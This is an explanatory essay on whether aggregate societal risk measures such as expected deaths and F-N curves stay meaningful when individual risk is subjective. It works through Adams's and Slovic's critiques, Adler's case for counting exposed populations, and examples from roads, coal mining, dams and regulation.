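# Is aggregate societal risk meaningful if individual risk is subjective?

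## What is being added, and what "subjective" can mean

Aggregate societal risk is the harm that a hazard may do to a whole population, expressed as a single number or curve. Safety regulators use such measures when they license chemical plants, plan flood defences or decide how much of a toxin drinking water may contain. To calculate the most common measure, an assessor (the person or body whose probabilities are used) estimates each person's chance of dying from the hazard and adds up the chances.

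Some writers on risk object to adding individual risks together. They hold that a person's risk depends on what that person knows, values and is willing to chance, and that two people's risks share no scale on which they could be added. This view draws much of its material from the geographer John Adams and the psychologist Paul Slovic. Both "societal risk" and "subjective" have more than one meaning in this dispute, so an argument can succeed on one meaning and fail on another.

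### Individual risk, expected deaths and societal risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive's guide to its decisions, distinguishes a hazard from a risk. A hazard is something with the potential to do harm, such as a store of flammable gas. The risk is the chance that the gas harms someone in a way the assessor has specified.

Individual risk is the probability that a hazard kills or harms one specified person, who may be hypothetical, in a stated period, often a year or a lifetime. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2011) explain in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* that Dutch rules on industrial hazards use an average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot. American agencies often use the most heavily exposed person instead. These hypothetical people help planners draw boundaries on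 a map. But multiplying their risk by the number of real residents would usually overstate the deaths, because real residents spend time elsewhere, such as at work.

Expected deaths are the probability-weighted average number of deaths from a hazard. To see where the figure comes from, count each person as 1 if the hazard kills them in the period and as 0 if it does not. The average value of that count is the person's individual risk, p. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so for n people:

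expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds whether or not the deaths are linked. If n people all face the same risk p, the sum is n × p. Risk assessors also call the sum population risk, and *Risk Metrics*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists it as potential loss of life.

The same individual risk can go with very different totals. Adler (2005), in *Against "Individual Risk"*, imagines a waste dump that affects 10,000 people, a workplace toxin that reaches 1 million workers and a chemical in the drinking water of 100 million, with everyone facing a 1 in 1 million risk of death. Multiplication gives 0.01, 1 and 100 expected deaths. If the risks are independent, so that one death makes no other death more or less likely, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That comes to about 1% for the dump, 63% for the workplace and almost 100% for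 the water. (The workplace figure is below 100% because the toxin may kill two or three workers, or none.)

A rule based only on individual risk treats these hazards alike. American agencies have many such rules. For example, Adler reports that the Food and Drug Administration has traditionally treated a risk below 1 in 1 million from certain carcinogens in food as negligible.

"Societal risk" has two meanings. HSE reserves the term for concern about multiple deaths in a single event, such as a train crash or a reactor accident. Adler reports that risk assessors sometimes use it for population risk, the total number of deaths from a hazard, however they occur. Some authors use it for both. Coppola and Hall (1981), in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared the "societal risk" of natural and man-made hazards using both expected values and curves of frequency against consequence.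 From here on, "societal risk" means the chance that a single event kills many people, not expected deaths.

The usual way to show societal risk is the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Risk Curve* builds one from two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 a year, and one that kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. Both accidents kill at least 10 people, so F is 0.011 a year for N up to 10. Only the larger accident kills more than 10, so F is 0.001 a year for N from 11 to 100, and zero above 100.

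The area under the curve is 10 × 0.011 plus 90 × 0.001, or 0.2, which is also the expected number of deaths per year. An assessor can therefore calculate the expected deaths from an F-N curve, but can't recover the curve from the expected deaths.

### Why individual risks leave societal risk open

Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 1 million risk of death a year. In one case, each owns an appliance that may electrocute its owner and nobody else, and the faults are independent. In another, they all live below one dam that has a 1 in 1 million chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill them all.

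| | Faulty appliances | One dam |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without a death | about 37% | 99.9999% |
| Events that kill 1 or more | about one a year | one in a million years |
| Events that kill 1,000 or more | none | one in a million years |

No resident could tell the two situations apart by looking at their own risk, and neither could a regulator who looked only at expected deaths. But the F-N curves are very different, with a single high point at N = 1 for the appliances and a very low, flat line from one death to a million for the dam.

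The difference lies in how the deaths are linked. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work this out for two people with risks p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their deaths:

expected deaths = p₁ + p₂

chance that both die = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation appears only in the expression for the probability that both people die. In their example, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other a 1 in 4 chance, so the expected number of deaths is 0.75 whatever the correlation. If the risks are independent, the probability that both die is 1 in 8. The strongest possible positive correlation raises it to 1 in 4, and the strongest negative correlation lowers it to zero. With more than two people, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the whole distribution.

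It is possible to know each individual risk without knowing how the risks are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a planner who has enough earthquake protection to secure two buildings out of three. If the planner fully secures two and leaves the third unprotected, exactly one building will collapse. If the planner spreads the protection evenly, each building has a 1 in 3 chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but their distribution is unknown. The buildings might stand or fall together, with a 1 in 3 chance that all three collapse, or exactly one might always collapse. The links depend on the soil, the siting of the buildings and where the earthquake starts, and Blanchet and colleagues note that these may be difficult to estimate.

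Jonkman and colleagues point out that a limit on individual risk does not by itself keep large accidents rare, and the Dutch rules for industrial sites accordingly have a separate criterion for societal risk. For the argument about subjectivity, it matters that societal risk needs one more judgement than expected deaths do, and that assessors may disagree about it even where they agree on every individual's risk.

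### Four things that may be subjective

Two neighbours of a chemical plant can disagree about "the risk" in quite different ways.

Two people may hold different probabilities because they have different information. One used to work at the plant and knows that a valve sticks; the other has read only the company's leaflet. A subjective probability is a particular assessor's degree of belief, given the information they have. Not every writer thinks of probability this way. In *On individual risk*, Dawid (2017) surveys nine conceptions of it, including frequency and personal belief, and still finds individual risk "subtle and elusive".

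Experts' risk estimates also differ. Jonkman and colleagues report that, for rare industrial accidents, the calculated position of risk contours (lines on a map joining places of equal individual risk) varied by orders of magnitude with the model and the engineer's judgement. The Dutch authorities responded by prescribing a single model, which made the figures more uniform for licensing but did not settle which of the earlier models had been right.

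The neighbours may also agree on the chance of an accident but disagree about how bad the harm would be. A hand injury is worse for a violinist than for most people. Death at 30 takes away more years than death at 85, and people differ on whether that makes it worse. The expected number of deaths does not reflect these differences, because by convention each death counts as one.

People also judge a risk by whether they dread it, whether they chose it and whether they can control it. One neighbour moved to the area for a job at the plant, while the other lived there before it was built. *Gauging Societal Concerns* (Mansfield, 2003), produced for HSE, lists 26 such factors, including lack of choice, unfairness, dread and distrust of the people in charge. The list draws on research by Slovic and others into how lay people judge risk.

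How much risk people accept seems to depend greatly on whether they choose it. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, people accept a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100 from mountain climbing, which they take up for their own benefit, but only 1 in 1 million from a factory or a gas filling station, which others impose on them. These levels differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though the outcome in each case is death.

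Finally, two people can agree on the probability, the harm and how the risk feels, and still differ in their willingness to take it. Someone who cares only about expected deaths will be indifferent between the faulty appliances and the dam. A person who would pay to exchange the dam for the appliances is catastrophe-averse in Bernard and colleagues' sense, which means preferring the hazard whose death toll varies less when two hazards have the same expected deaths.

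Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people. Each person's risk is tiny, but the expected number of deaths is 120. Kent argues that the gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, and that how much worse it is depends on how averse one is to global catastrophe. Most people may not share this aversion. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of people's attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

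These forms of subjectivity relate to the calculation of expected deaths in different ways. The assessor's probabilities are used directly in the sum. Judgements about how bad each death is would also enter, but by convention every death counts as one. Dread, choice and willingness to gamble do not enter at all. So a critic who points to dread objects that the figure omits something people care about, whereas a critic who points to differing probabilities objects that there is no single figure to report. Answering one objection may not answer the other.

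### Three kinds of adding

"Adding up risk" is also ambiguous. In Adler's example, the assessor sums the risks from one hazard across everyone exposed to it. This requires probabilities that can be added together, and an assessor willing to count one person's death together with another's.

Adding across scenarios combines the different ways things can go wrong. TU Delft's textbook, for example, combines an accident that kills 10 people with one that kills 100. In practice, TU Delft has assessors work from a finite set of scenarios because they rarely know the full distribution of damage, so the total omits any scenario they leave out.

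Overlaps between scenarios also cause problems. To get a national F-N curve for flooding, Jonkman and colleagues added the curves of the separate dike rings, which are low-lying areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. This first approximation assumes that floods in different rings never coincide. But one storm can flood several rings at once, and they found that this significantly affects the national level of societal risk. The expected number of deaths would be the same whether or not floods coincided, provided that the figures for each ring stayed the same.

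Adding across assessors means merging opinions. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1 million. It would make no sense to sum these estimates, because they concern the same accident. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, while their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100,000. If the accident would kill 100 people, the expected deaths are 0.005 a year using the ordinary average and 0.001 using the geometric mean. The engineers' evidence alone doesn't determine which to use.

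It is easy to confuse adding risks across people with adding them across assessors. A regulator who estimates the risk to each of a million residents is the only assessor. If the regulator instead asks each resident to state their own risk and sums the replies, there are a million assessors, and the sum mixes differences in exposure with differences in knowledge and temperament. The claim that individual risk is subjective does not count equally against both procedures.

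The question in the title therefore has several parts. Can a single assessor's probabilities for different people be meaningfully added together? Whose probabilities should be used when assessors disagree? Are harms to different people similar enough to count together? Should dread, choice and willingness to take risks be included in the total or considered alongside it?

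## The argument that risks have no common scale

The case that risks share no scale draws mainly on three writers. Adams (1995) wrote in *Risk* that experts' measurements of risk signify "very little". He supported this in *Risky Business* (1999) with examples from roads, cancer tests and mad cow disease. In 2002 he and the anthropologist Michael Thompson wrote HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*. Its abstract begins "Risk is subjective", because, they argue, the word refers to a future that exists only in the imagination. Slovic (1997) reached a similar view in *The Risk Game* from research on how people perceive danger.

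None of the three presents a formal argument against totals, but a critic of totals could build one from their work:

1. A probability of harm is a judgement about the future, and assessors judge differently. ("Subjective" here means that the probability depends on the assessor's information and assumptions.)
2. An average over a population does not give the risk of any particular person in it. (This need not be subjective at all. A drunk driver and a sober one face different dangers as a matter of fact.)
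3. People differ in how much they value the rewards of a risk and how badly they take the losses, and no common unit exists for either. ("Subjective" refers to how good or bad an outcome is.)
4. People act on their beliefs about a risk, and their actions change it. ("Subjective" covers both how dangerous the risk feels and how much danger a person will accept.)
5. Every way of counting deaths reflects a view about which deaths matter. ("Subjective" refers to the values of whoever chooses the measure.)
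6. Therefore, nobody can add individual risks into one figure that measures the danger to society.

The meaning of "subjective" changes from step to step, so the premises support one another less than they seem to. For example, someone could agree that people value losses differently and still think that one assessor's probabilities can be added.

### Real danger and "real risk"

Slovic accepts that dangers are real but denies that there is any such thing as "real risk". He regards risk as a concept that people invented to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. A nuclear engineer's estimate of the chance of an accident depends on a model, and the engineer has to decide what to put in the model and which inputs to trust. Lay people also have models and assumptions, though theirs are less formal and sometimes very different.

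Tests for cancer-causing chemicals show how much a risk estimate can depend on the model. As Adams explains, laboratories give animals high doses to get clear results, and often end up with a single data point. An assessor must then extrapolate to the much lower doses that people receive. In a linear model, half the dose carries half the risk, while in a threshold model there is no risk below a certain dose. Adams reproduces a graph of five such models from the US National Research Council. They roughly agree at high doses, but at typical human exposures their estimates can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

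If one model predicted 100 deaths, another could predict 0.01. Adams concludes that culture, not science, determines which model an agency picks. American regulators preferred the linear model for all carcinogens, while European regulators used threshold models for carcinogens that do not directly affect DNA.

This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a total, but adding doesn't cause it. The estimate for each person already contains the factor of 10,000, so someone who refused to add would find it just as hard to tell a single resident whether the water was safe.

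Slovic also has a more general reason for denying that risk is an objective quantity. He compares the concept of risk to that of a game. A game may have a time limit, opponents or a way of winning, but none of these is essential to being a game. He holds that a risk may likewise be characterised by its probability, by whether people chose it or by whether it is fair, but that none of these is essential to being a risk.

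If he is right, a regulator should not call expected deaths "the risk", as if nothing else could be called that. The regulator could still report the same number as "expected deaths".

### The average driver

In the 1990s British officials wanted a "Richter scale" for risk, a list of familiar dangers against which people could compare new ones. The chief medical officer's report for 1995 included such a table, which put the yearly risk of death in a road accident at 1 in 8,000. This figure is the number of people killed on the roads in a year divided by the whole population.

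Adams points out that the number was out of date, since the latest statistics gave 1 in 15,686. His main objection is that neither number would help a particular driver. From the literature on road safety he takes four comparisons:

- a young man is 100 times more likely to be in a severe crash than a middle-aged woman
- someone driving at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is 134 times more likely to die than someone driving at 10 a.m.
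- someone with a personality disorder is 10 times more likely to die
- someone at two and a half times the legal alcohol limit is 20 times more likely to die.

If these factors were independent, they could be multiplied to give 100 × 134 × 10 × 20 = 2,680,000. A disturbed, drunken young man driving in the early hours would then be about 2.7 million times more likely to have a serious accident than a sober middle-aged woman on her way to church.

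Adams says that the factors are not independent. More of the drivers at 3 a.m. are young, drunk or disturbed, so part of the factor of 134 reflects who is driving rather than the hour, and multiplying the factors counts the same drivers' recklessness more than once. The true ratio is probably far below 2.7 million. Even if it were a thousand times smaller, the average would still be a poor guide for either driver.

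A second example is the relative safety of flying and driving, which depends on the driver, the road and the length of the trip. Airlines have 0.6 deaths per billion miles and roads have 24, so people often say that flying is safer. But Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, noted that the road figure includes pedestrians and drunken young men, and that rural interstate highways are much safer than the average road. Most air crashes happen at take-off or landing, so short flights are more dangerous per mile. Evans calculated that a sober, belted 40-year-old in a large car is slightly less likely to die on a 600-mile interstate drive than on a flight of the same length. For the same driver, flying 300 miles is about twice as risky as driving.

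These examples are strong evidence against giving everyone the same number. They also raise the reference class problem, which is how to choose the group of similar cases used to estimate a person's probability. But they do not show that numbers are useless, because Evans corrected one set of statistics by using more detailed ones.

### Rewards and losses

Adams argues that, outside finance, neither the rewards of taking risks nor the losses from accidents have a common unit of measurement. People take risks for money, love, revenge or a rush of adrenaline. Their accidents range from a bent bumper to a death, and there is no formula for how many bent bumpers equal a death. The same kind of event can also affect people differently, since slipping on ice is a game for a child but may kill an old person. Adams concludes that cost-benefit analysis is unworkable because it requires expressing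 all these rewards and losses in one unit.

He adds that institutions usually count only the losses. At a seminar he gave for a large company's risk managers, one of them said colleagues called them the "sales prevention department". Another department, often marketing, handled rewards, and nobody was clearly responsible for weighing losses and rewards together.

This is a good objection to any claim that we can judge whether to allow an activity by its total harm. It has much less force against expected deaths, because that figure leaves out bumpers and adrenaline and so doesn't require weighing them against deaths. The figure does count every death equally, which people may reject. A regulator who then compares deaths with costs needs a common unit, usually the value of a statistical life (the total a group would pay for a small reduction in risk that is expected to prevent one death among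 them).

### Why a feared road can have a good record

Adams thinks of each person as having a "risk thermostat". People accept a certain level of danger in return for the rewards, and they adjust their behaviour when the danger seems to rise above or fall below that level. This adjustment is called risk compensation. Adams (1997) gives the example of anti-lock brakes in *Hard facts and erratic people*. Some insurers offered discounts to drivers who had them, then withdrew the discounts after claims suggested that these drivers felt safer and drove more recklessly.

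People also adjust to danger they perceive by taking more care. On a busy road that residents fear, parents forbid their children to cross, old people stay away, and fit adults cross quickly and carefully. Few people die there, so engineers class the road as safe and see no need to slow the traffic.

This affected public spending. In *Why talk of risk is full of hazards*, Hinde (1997) reports that in 1991 the most senior civil servant at Britain's Department of Transport said the department would judge spending on traffic calming by casualty savings, not "anxiety relief".

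The national figures may be misleading in the same way. According to Adams, road accidents in Britain killed about a third as many children in the late 1990s as in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic and a 20 mph limit. He attributes this to parents keeping their children indoors. In *Risk and Culture*, Adams (2016) cites a study of English schools in which 80% of 7- and 8-year-olds went to school unaccompanied in 1971, and only 9% in 1990. The main reasons parents gave were fear of strangers and traffic.

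For example, suppose people cross a quiet road 1,000 times a day, and each crossing carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death. That gives about 0.037 expected deaths a year. If traffic then grows until each crossing is five times as dangerous, and people respond by crossing only 100 times a day, expected deaths fall to about 0.018 a year.

Deaths have halved, but the road is five times as dangerous to anyone who crosses it. The yearly total correctly forecasts deaths, given how people now behave. The engineer's mistake is to use it to measure how dangerous the road is to cross, or how much the traffic harms the people who live there. For example, neighbours on opposite sides no longer know each other, a loss that death counts don't include.

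Adams draws the more radical conclusion that publishing a measurement of risk changes the risk itself. He says the purpose of measuring a risk is to guide behaviour, and people respond to forecasts of risk, whereas clouds do not respond to weather forecasts. He compares this effect to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

One of Adams's examples is a 1995 warning by British officials that newer contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots. This meant an estimated increase from two deaths a year to four, but many women stopped taking the pills, and an estimated 8,000 extra abortions followed. Adams observes that even the doubled risk of death was far below that of abortion or pregnancy.

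The officials would have done better to predict how women would respond. Adams doubts that any model could predict all the consequences of such an intervention, and his doubt is a fair reason to distrust a forecast that assumes people won't change their behavior. However, he judges the warning by comparing yearly deaths and numbers of abortions, which are population totals.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per worker

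Even when everyone agrees to consider only deaths, someone must decide how to express them. Slovic lists nine ways, including deaths per million people in the population, deaths per facility, deaths per ton of a toxin released, and loss of life expectancy.

Each measure implies a view about which deaths matter more. If a regulator measures lost life expectancy, the death of someone with 50 years left counts five times as much as the death of someone with 10. A simple count gives the two deaths equal weight, and does the same for a sudden death and one after a long illness. Slovic argues that equal weighting is also a value judgement.

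His main example, taken from the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch, is coal mining between 1950 and 1970. Over that period, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell greatly, but accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may care more about the first measure, and a labour leader may care more about the second.

Slovic says whether each rate rose or fell but gives no figures for either. The Time magazine article *Industrial Safety* reported that mining killed one in every 550 US coal miners in 1968, or about 1.8 per 1,000. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners that year, so the figure is a poor indication of the trend.

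The two rates can diverge because they are linked by productivity:

deaths per ton = deaths per worker ÷ tons per worker

Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons of coal in a year and 2 of them die. After new machinery arrives, 400 miners dig the same amount and 1 dies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 1,000 | 400 |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per million tons | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 2 | 2.5 |

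Producing the coal now kills half as many people, but a miner's job is a quarter more dangerous. Both can be true because the first rate measures deaths for the coal produced, while the second measures the chance that a person who takes the job will die. There is no neutral way to choose one of them as "the" risk of mining. But both rates must have a definite meaning, since otherwise they could not move in opposite directions.

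How an assessor presents a figure also matters. Slovic describes an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 68% of surgery patients survive the first year, and another read the equivalent statement that 32% die. The share who chose radiation rose from 18% to 44% when the researchers gave all the statistics as deaths, and doctors were as susceptible as lay people. A regulator who publishes a total should therefore expect the wording to affect the response.

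### The four cultural types

Adams and Thompson use cultural theory to try to explain why people continue to disagree about a risk when they have the same evidence. The anthropologist Mary Douglas developed the theory and then applied it to risk with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It classifies ways of life by how far imposed rules constrain people and how strongly people belong to a group. This gives four types, which Adams illustrates with the debate over whether mad cow disease (BSE) could spread to people who ate beef.

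| Type | Imposed rules | Group ties | View of nature | Response to BSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Robust | Let shoppers decide for themselves |
| Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Fragile | Take precautions and open up the expert committees |
| Hierarchist | Strong | Strong | Manageable within limits | Reassure the public and commission research |
| Fatalist | Strong | Weak | Unpredictable | Carry on as before |

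Without proof either way, an individualist assumes that something is safe, while an egalitarian assumes that it is dangerous. More research may not settle their disagreement, because each interprets a scientist's "don't know" as support for what they already believe.

Some evidence supports the theory. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, surveyed people's worldviews and found that they correlated with the dangers people worried about, such as environmental disaster or the breakdown of markets. Later researchers improved his questions and applied them to other hazards. Adams's own evidence is weaker. He sorted press comments about BSE into the four types, which shows that the types can describe a debate but not that they predict anyone's views. He also reports that the 2002 study for HSE predicted that egalitarians would complain of too little regulation and individualists of too much, and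 that this had proved right more than a decade later. But most safety regulators could probably have predicted the same without the theory.

Critics reply that cultural type accounts for only a modest part of the variation in how people perceive risks, and that the questionnaires are unreliable. Others find the theory circular, because if we call people egalitarian for fearing technology, we cannot then use their egalitarianism to explain the fear. Adams makes the theory harder to test by saying that average people can fall into any or all of the categories, depending on the circumstances. *Cultural Theory and Risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) considers the theory's fundamental ideas still pertinent, but says that later research applied them with "varying degrees of success".

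The argument against totals requires that people keep disagreeing about probabilities. They may do so for many reasons, so the argument does not depend on the theory. If the theory were entirely correct, it would suggest that each type has its own estimate of expected deaths. We would then have to choose among several totals, which is a different problem from having none.

### The Royal Society's two reports

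A similar disagreement divided the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment*, distinguished objective risk, which experts measure, from the risk that lay people perceive. As Adams recounts, the report defined risk as the probability of a particular adverse event in a stated period, and held that risk "obeys all the formal laws of combining probabilities". It also defined "detriment", a numerical measure of expected harm, which assessors might express in pounds or lost years of life.

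The Royal Society returned to the subject in 1992 with *Risk Analysis, Perception and Management*. This time it included social scientists, who could not agree with the physical scientists. According to Hinde, engineers, statisticians and natural scientists wrote the first four chapters and kept the distinction between objective and perceived risk. Social scientists wrote the fifth and began it by saying that this separation was "no longer a mainstream position". At the launch, a psychologist asked the meeting to drop the phrase "social construction of risk", and shouting and hissing broke out. The Society states on its website that the publication "is not a Royal Society report".

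The two sides seem to have disagreed less about the number of deaths than about how to interpret it. In Hinde's account of the roads, for instance, both accept that fewer children die than in the 1920s. The engineers conclude that the roads are safer, but Adams replies that children are no longer on them.

Adams thought that the 1992 group failed because its members did not distinguish between different kinds of risk. People perceive some risks directly, such as the risk of falling out of a tree. They need science to perceive others, such as cholera. He calls a third kind "virtual risks", which scientists do not understand or cannot agree on. In the 1990s, his examples included BSE and global warming.

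On this view, some hazards leave more room for subjective judgement than others. Adams credits science with greatly reducing deaths from infectious disease, and told Hinde that there was scope for cultural relativism in the "murky area" of virtual risk.

Both camps later softened their positions. About ten years after the row, Times Higher Education reported that a government chief scientist, David Fisk, had told a Royal Society meeting that "Richter scales are for Neanderthals". In 2005 the Food Standards Agency asked the Society to hold a workshop, which resulted in *Social science insights for risk assessment*. Scientists and social scientists examined BSE transmission and fish consumption, and proposed five principles for assessing risks.

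### What insurers need to get right

Insurers make a living from measuring risks, which is an obvious objection to the claim that risks cannot be measured. Adams replies in *Risky Business* that insurers do not need to know any particular customer's risk: "The sum that the insurance business must get right is the average risk." Insurers even benefit from not knowing more, since careful customers would see no point in buying cover if they knew how safe they were.

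This argument answers the claim that an insurance premium measures your own risk. But anyone who makes it has to accept much of the case for aggregate risk, because an assessor who has the right average risk for a population also has the right expected number of deaths.

Suppose a million people have an average yearly risk of death of 1 in 8,000, which gives 125 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that 1% of them are reckless and a hundred times as likely to die as the rest. Each reckless person then faces a risk of about 1 in 160, and each careful person about 1 in 16,000. Nobody faces the average risk, but the expected total is still 125 deaths, about half of them from each group.

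Adams's evidence about drivers shows that we cannot infer how risk is distributed from the total. Even his most extreme ratios do not undermine the total itself, but they are a reason to publish the distribution as well, particularly if the people who bear most of the risk did not choose it.

The concession has limits, because an insurer's average can go wrong if customers learn their own risks. If half of the careful people in the example cancelled their policies, the average risk among the remaining customers would rise to about 1 in 5,400, though nobody's own risk had changed. Adams sees this threat in genetic testing. This problem matters less to a regulator who counts a whole population, because people do not leave the population when they cancel a policy.

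A more important limit is the supply of data. In *Risk and Culture*, Adams says that only a few kinds of insurance, such as motor insurance, have large and fairly stable records, and that elsewhere actuaries have to put numbers on uncertainty. He says 45% of the building insurance premium on his London home is for terrorism cover, and that nobody in the industry could or would tell him where the number came from. He guesses someone made it up. The motor insurer's success does not justify confidence in a figure like that.

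Adams also relies on totals in his own arguments, most clearly about seat belts. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983. Evans credited the law with a 20% fall in deaths among drivers and front-seat passengers, and called this the most precise evaluation of any such law. Adams disagrees. He says a campaign against drunk driving began the same year, and that deaths fell by 23% between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. but by only 3% at other times, in line with the existing trend. In his view, the law saved no lives overall and moved some of the danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

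Whether or not he reads the data correctly, to say that the law produced no net saving of lives he has to add deaths among car occupants to deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, and count them equally. Elsewhere in the same work he calls statistics of death by accident and violence "perhaps the best available aggregate indicator" of how societies cope with directly perceived risk. Because these statistics count past deaths, he can use them without accepting any particular probability, but he cannot consistently use them while holding that deaths of different people are too unlike to add.

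### "Not neutral" and "not meaningful"

The conclusion that risks cannot be added depends on the claim that no measure of risk has meaning, so that evidence could not support or count against a statement such as "this plant will cause 0.2 expected deaths a year". Most of the evidence from roads, mines and hospitals supports only the claim that no measure is neutral, because whoever chooses it decides what to count and how to weigh it.

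A risk measure can omit something important and still be accurate about what it includes. Regulators then have reason to add other information but no clear reason to discard the measure. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, describes critics who instead argue that regulators should abandon quantified risk assessment because it cannot capture factors such as societal concern.

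Slovic holds that no measure of risk is neutral. Whoever controls the definition of risk, he says, controls which solution looks rational, and he wants the public to help choose that definition. But he also calls technical analysis "vital" for making decisions better informed, more consistent and more accountable. The analysis could hardly improve decisions in these ways if its results were meaningless.

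The abstract of Adams and Thompson's report is compatible with the same position, despite its opening words. In it, Adams and Thompson warn that attempts to manage risk will probably fail if they ignore rewards, exclude people with a stake or misjudge the type of risk. HSE could follow all this advice and still calculate expected deaths.

Adams on his own is harder to place. He says that expert measurements signify "very little" and concludes that risks come in "incommensurable forms", which comes close to claiming that the measurements have no meaning. But where there are good records, his use of death tolls and his account of what insurers need commit him only to the weaker claim. He goes further for virtual risks, saying that scientists may have too little information even to quote odds. Without a probability, there is nothing to multiply by the number of people exposed. But that obstacle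 is a lack of evidence, and it would remain even if everyone had the same values and willingness to take risks.

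## The case for adding up expected harm

If an assessor gives every person a probability of death, the expected number of deaths is the sum of those probabilities, whether they came from accident records or the assessor's own judgement. Supporters of adding start from this fact and argue that a regulator who ignores the total will overlook hazards that kill many people and waste money that could have saved lives. But they disagree about whether deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths, so they have proposed several rival totals.

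### Why the links between deaths drop out

Suppose Ann and Ben live near the same chemical plant. Let a be the probability that an accident kills both of them, b the probability that it kills only Ann, and c the probability that it kills only Ben. Then:

Ann's risk = a + b

Ben's risk = a + c

expected deaths = 2a + b + c = Ann's risk + Ben's risk

Now suppose the assessor learns that Ann and Ben work in the same building, and raises the probability that both die by 0.1. If their individual risks stay the same, the probability that only Ann dies and the probability that only Ben dies must each fall by 0.1. The assessor then expects 0.2 more deaths from accidents that kill both and 0.2 fewer from accidents that kill only one, so the expected total does not change.

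An assessor can also reach the total by adding the probability of at least one death, the probability of at least two, and so on. An accident that kills three people counts towards "one or more", "two or more" and "three or more", so it enters the sum three times, as it should:

expected deaths = P(1 or more) + P(2 or more) + P(3 or more) + …

An assessor can check this sum on the earlier example from Bernard and colleagues, with risks of 1 in 2 and 1 in 4:

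| Link between the deaths | At least one dies | Both die | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Strongest positive | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Strongest negative | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

This is also why the area under an F-N curve equals the expected deaths per year. An accident that kills 50 adds its frequency to the curve at each of the 50 points from 1 to 50.

None of these steps requires objective probabilities. An engineer who believes that Ann's risk of death is 1 in 2 and Ben's is 1 in 4 must, to be consistent, also accept that the expected number of deaths is 0.75. If a colleague gets a different total, it is because they disagree about the individual risks, as with the rival models of cancer risk.

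### The number of people exposed

Adler objects to American safety rules because so many of them depend on individual risk alone. His waste dump, workplace toxin and water supply, described earlier, carry the same individual risk but differ ten-thousandfold in expected deaths. He lists several limits of this kind:

| Rule | Individual risk that matters |
|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workplace carcinogens | Above 1 in 1,000 for any worker, the risk is "significant" |
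| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), hazardous waste | Above 1 in 10,000 for highly exposed people, EPA lists the substance |
| EPA, clean-up of toxic dumps | Lifetime risk for the most exposed person must end up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million |
| Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990 | Above 1 in 1 million for the most exposed person, EPA must consider stricter standards |
| House committee report on the 1996 pesticide law | A lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million is "negligible" |

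Congress wrote the Clean Air Act test into law. In other cases, such as workplace carcinogens and hazardous waste, the agencies chose individual risk without being explicitly told to.

Such a rule can miss large expected harms. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the rule would restrict a substance that gives each of 20 people a 1 in 5,000 chance, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.004 and the substance will almost certainly kill nobody. It would allow a substance that gives each of 2 million people a 1 in 20,000 chance, even though the expected number of deaths is 100 and the actual number will probably be close to that.

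Adler considers the defence that these rules are needed because many chemicals will kill someone if enough people are exposed to them, and an agency cannot remove them all, so it has to treat some level of risk as safe. He replies that the agency could set that level for the whole population's expected deaths instead. Federal programmes that deal with accidents generally look at the total. OSHA itself has traditionally used total deaths or lost working days for injuries, but individual risk for carcinogens.

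Population size matters all the more because a large number of deaths may leave no trace in the statistics. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 extra people out of 1,000:

- The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims.
- The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which patients would have been ill anyway.
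- The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which looks the same as random variation.

Hansson estimates that even the most sensitive studies of human populations may miss an increase in lifetime risk of 1 in 100. An increase of 1 in 1,000 among 100 million people would mean 100,000 deaths. A regulator could not find those deaths by counting, and would have to calculate them by multiplying the individual risk by the number of people.

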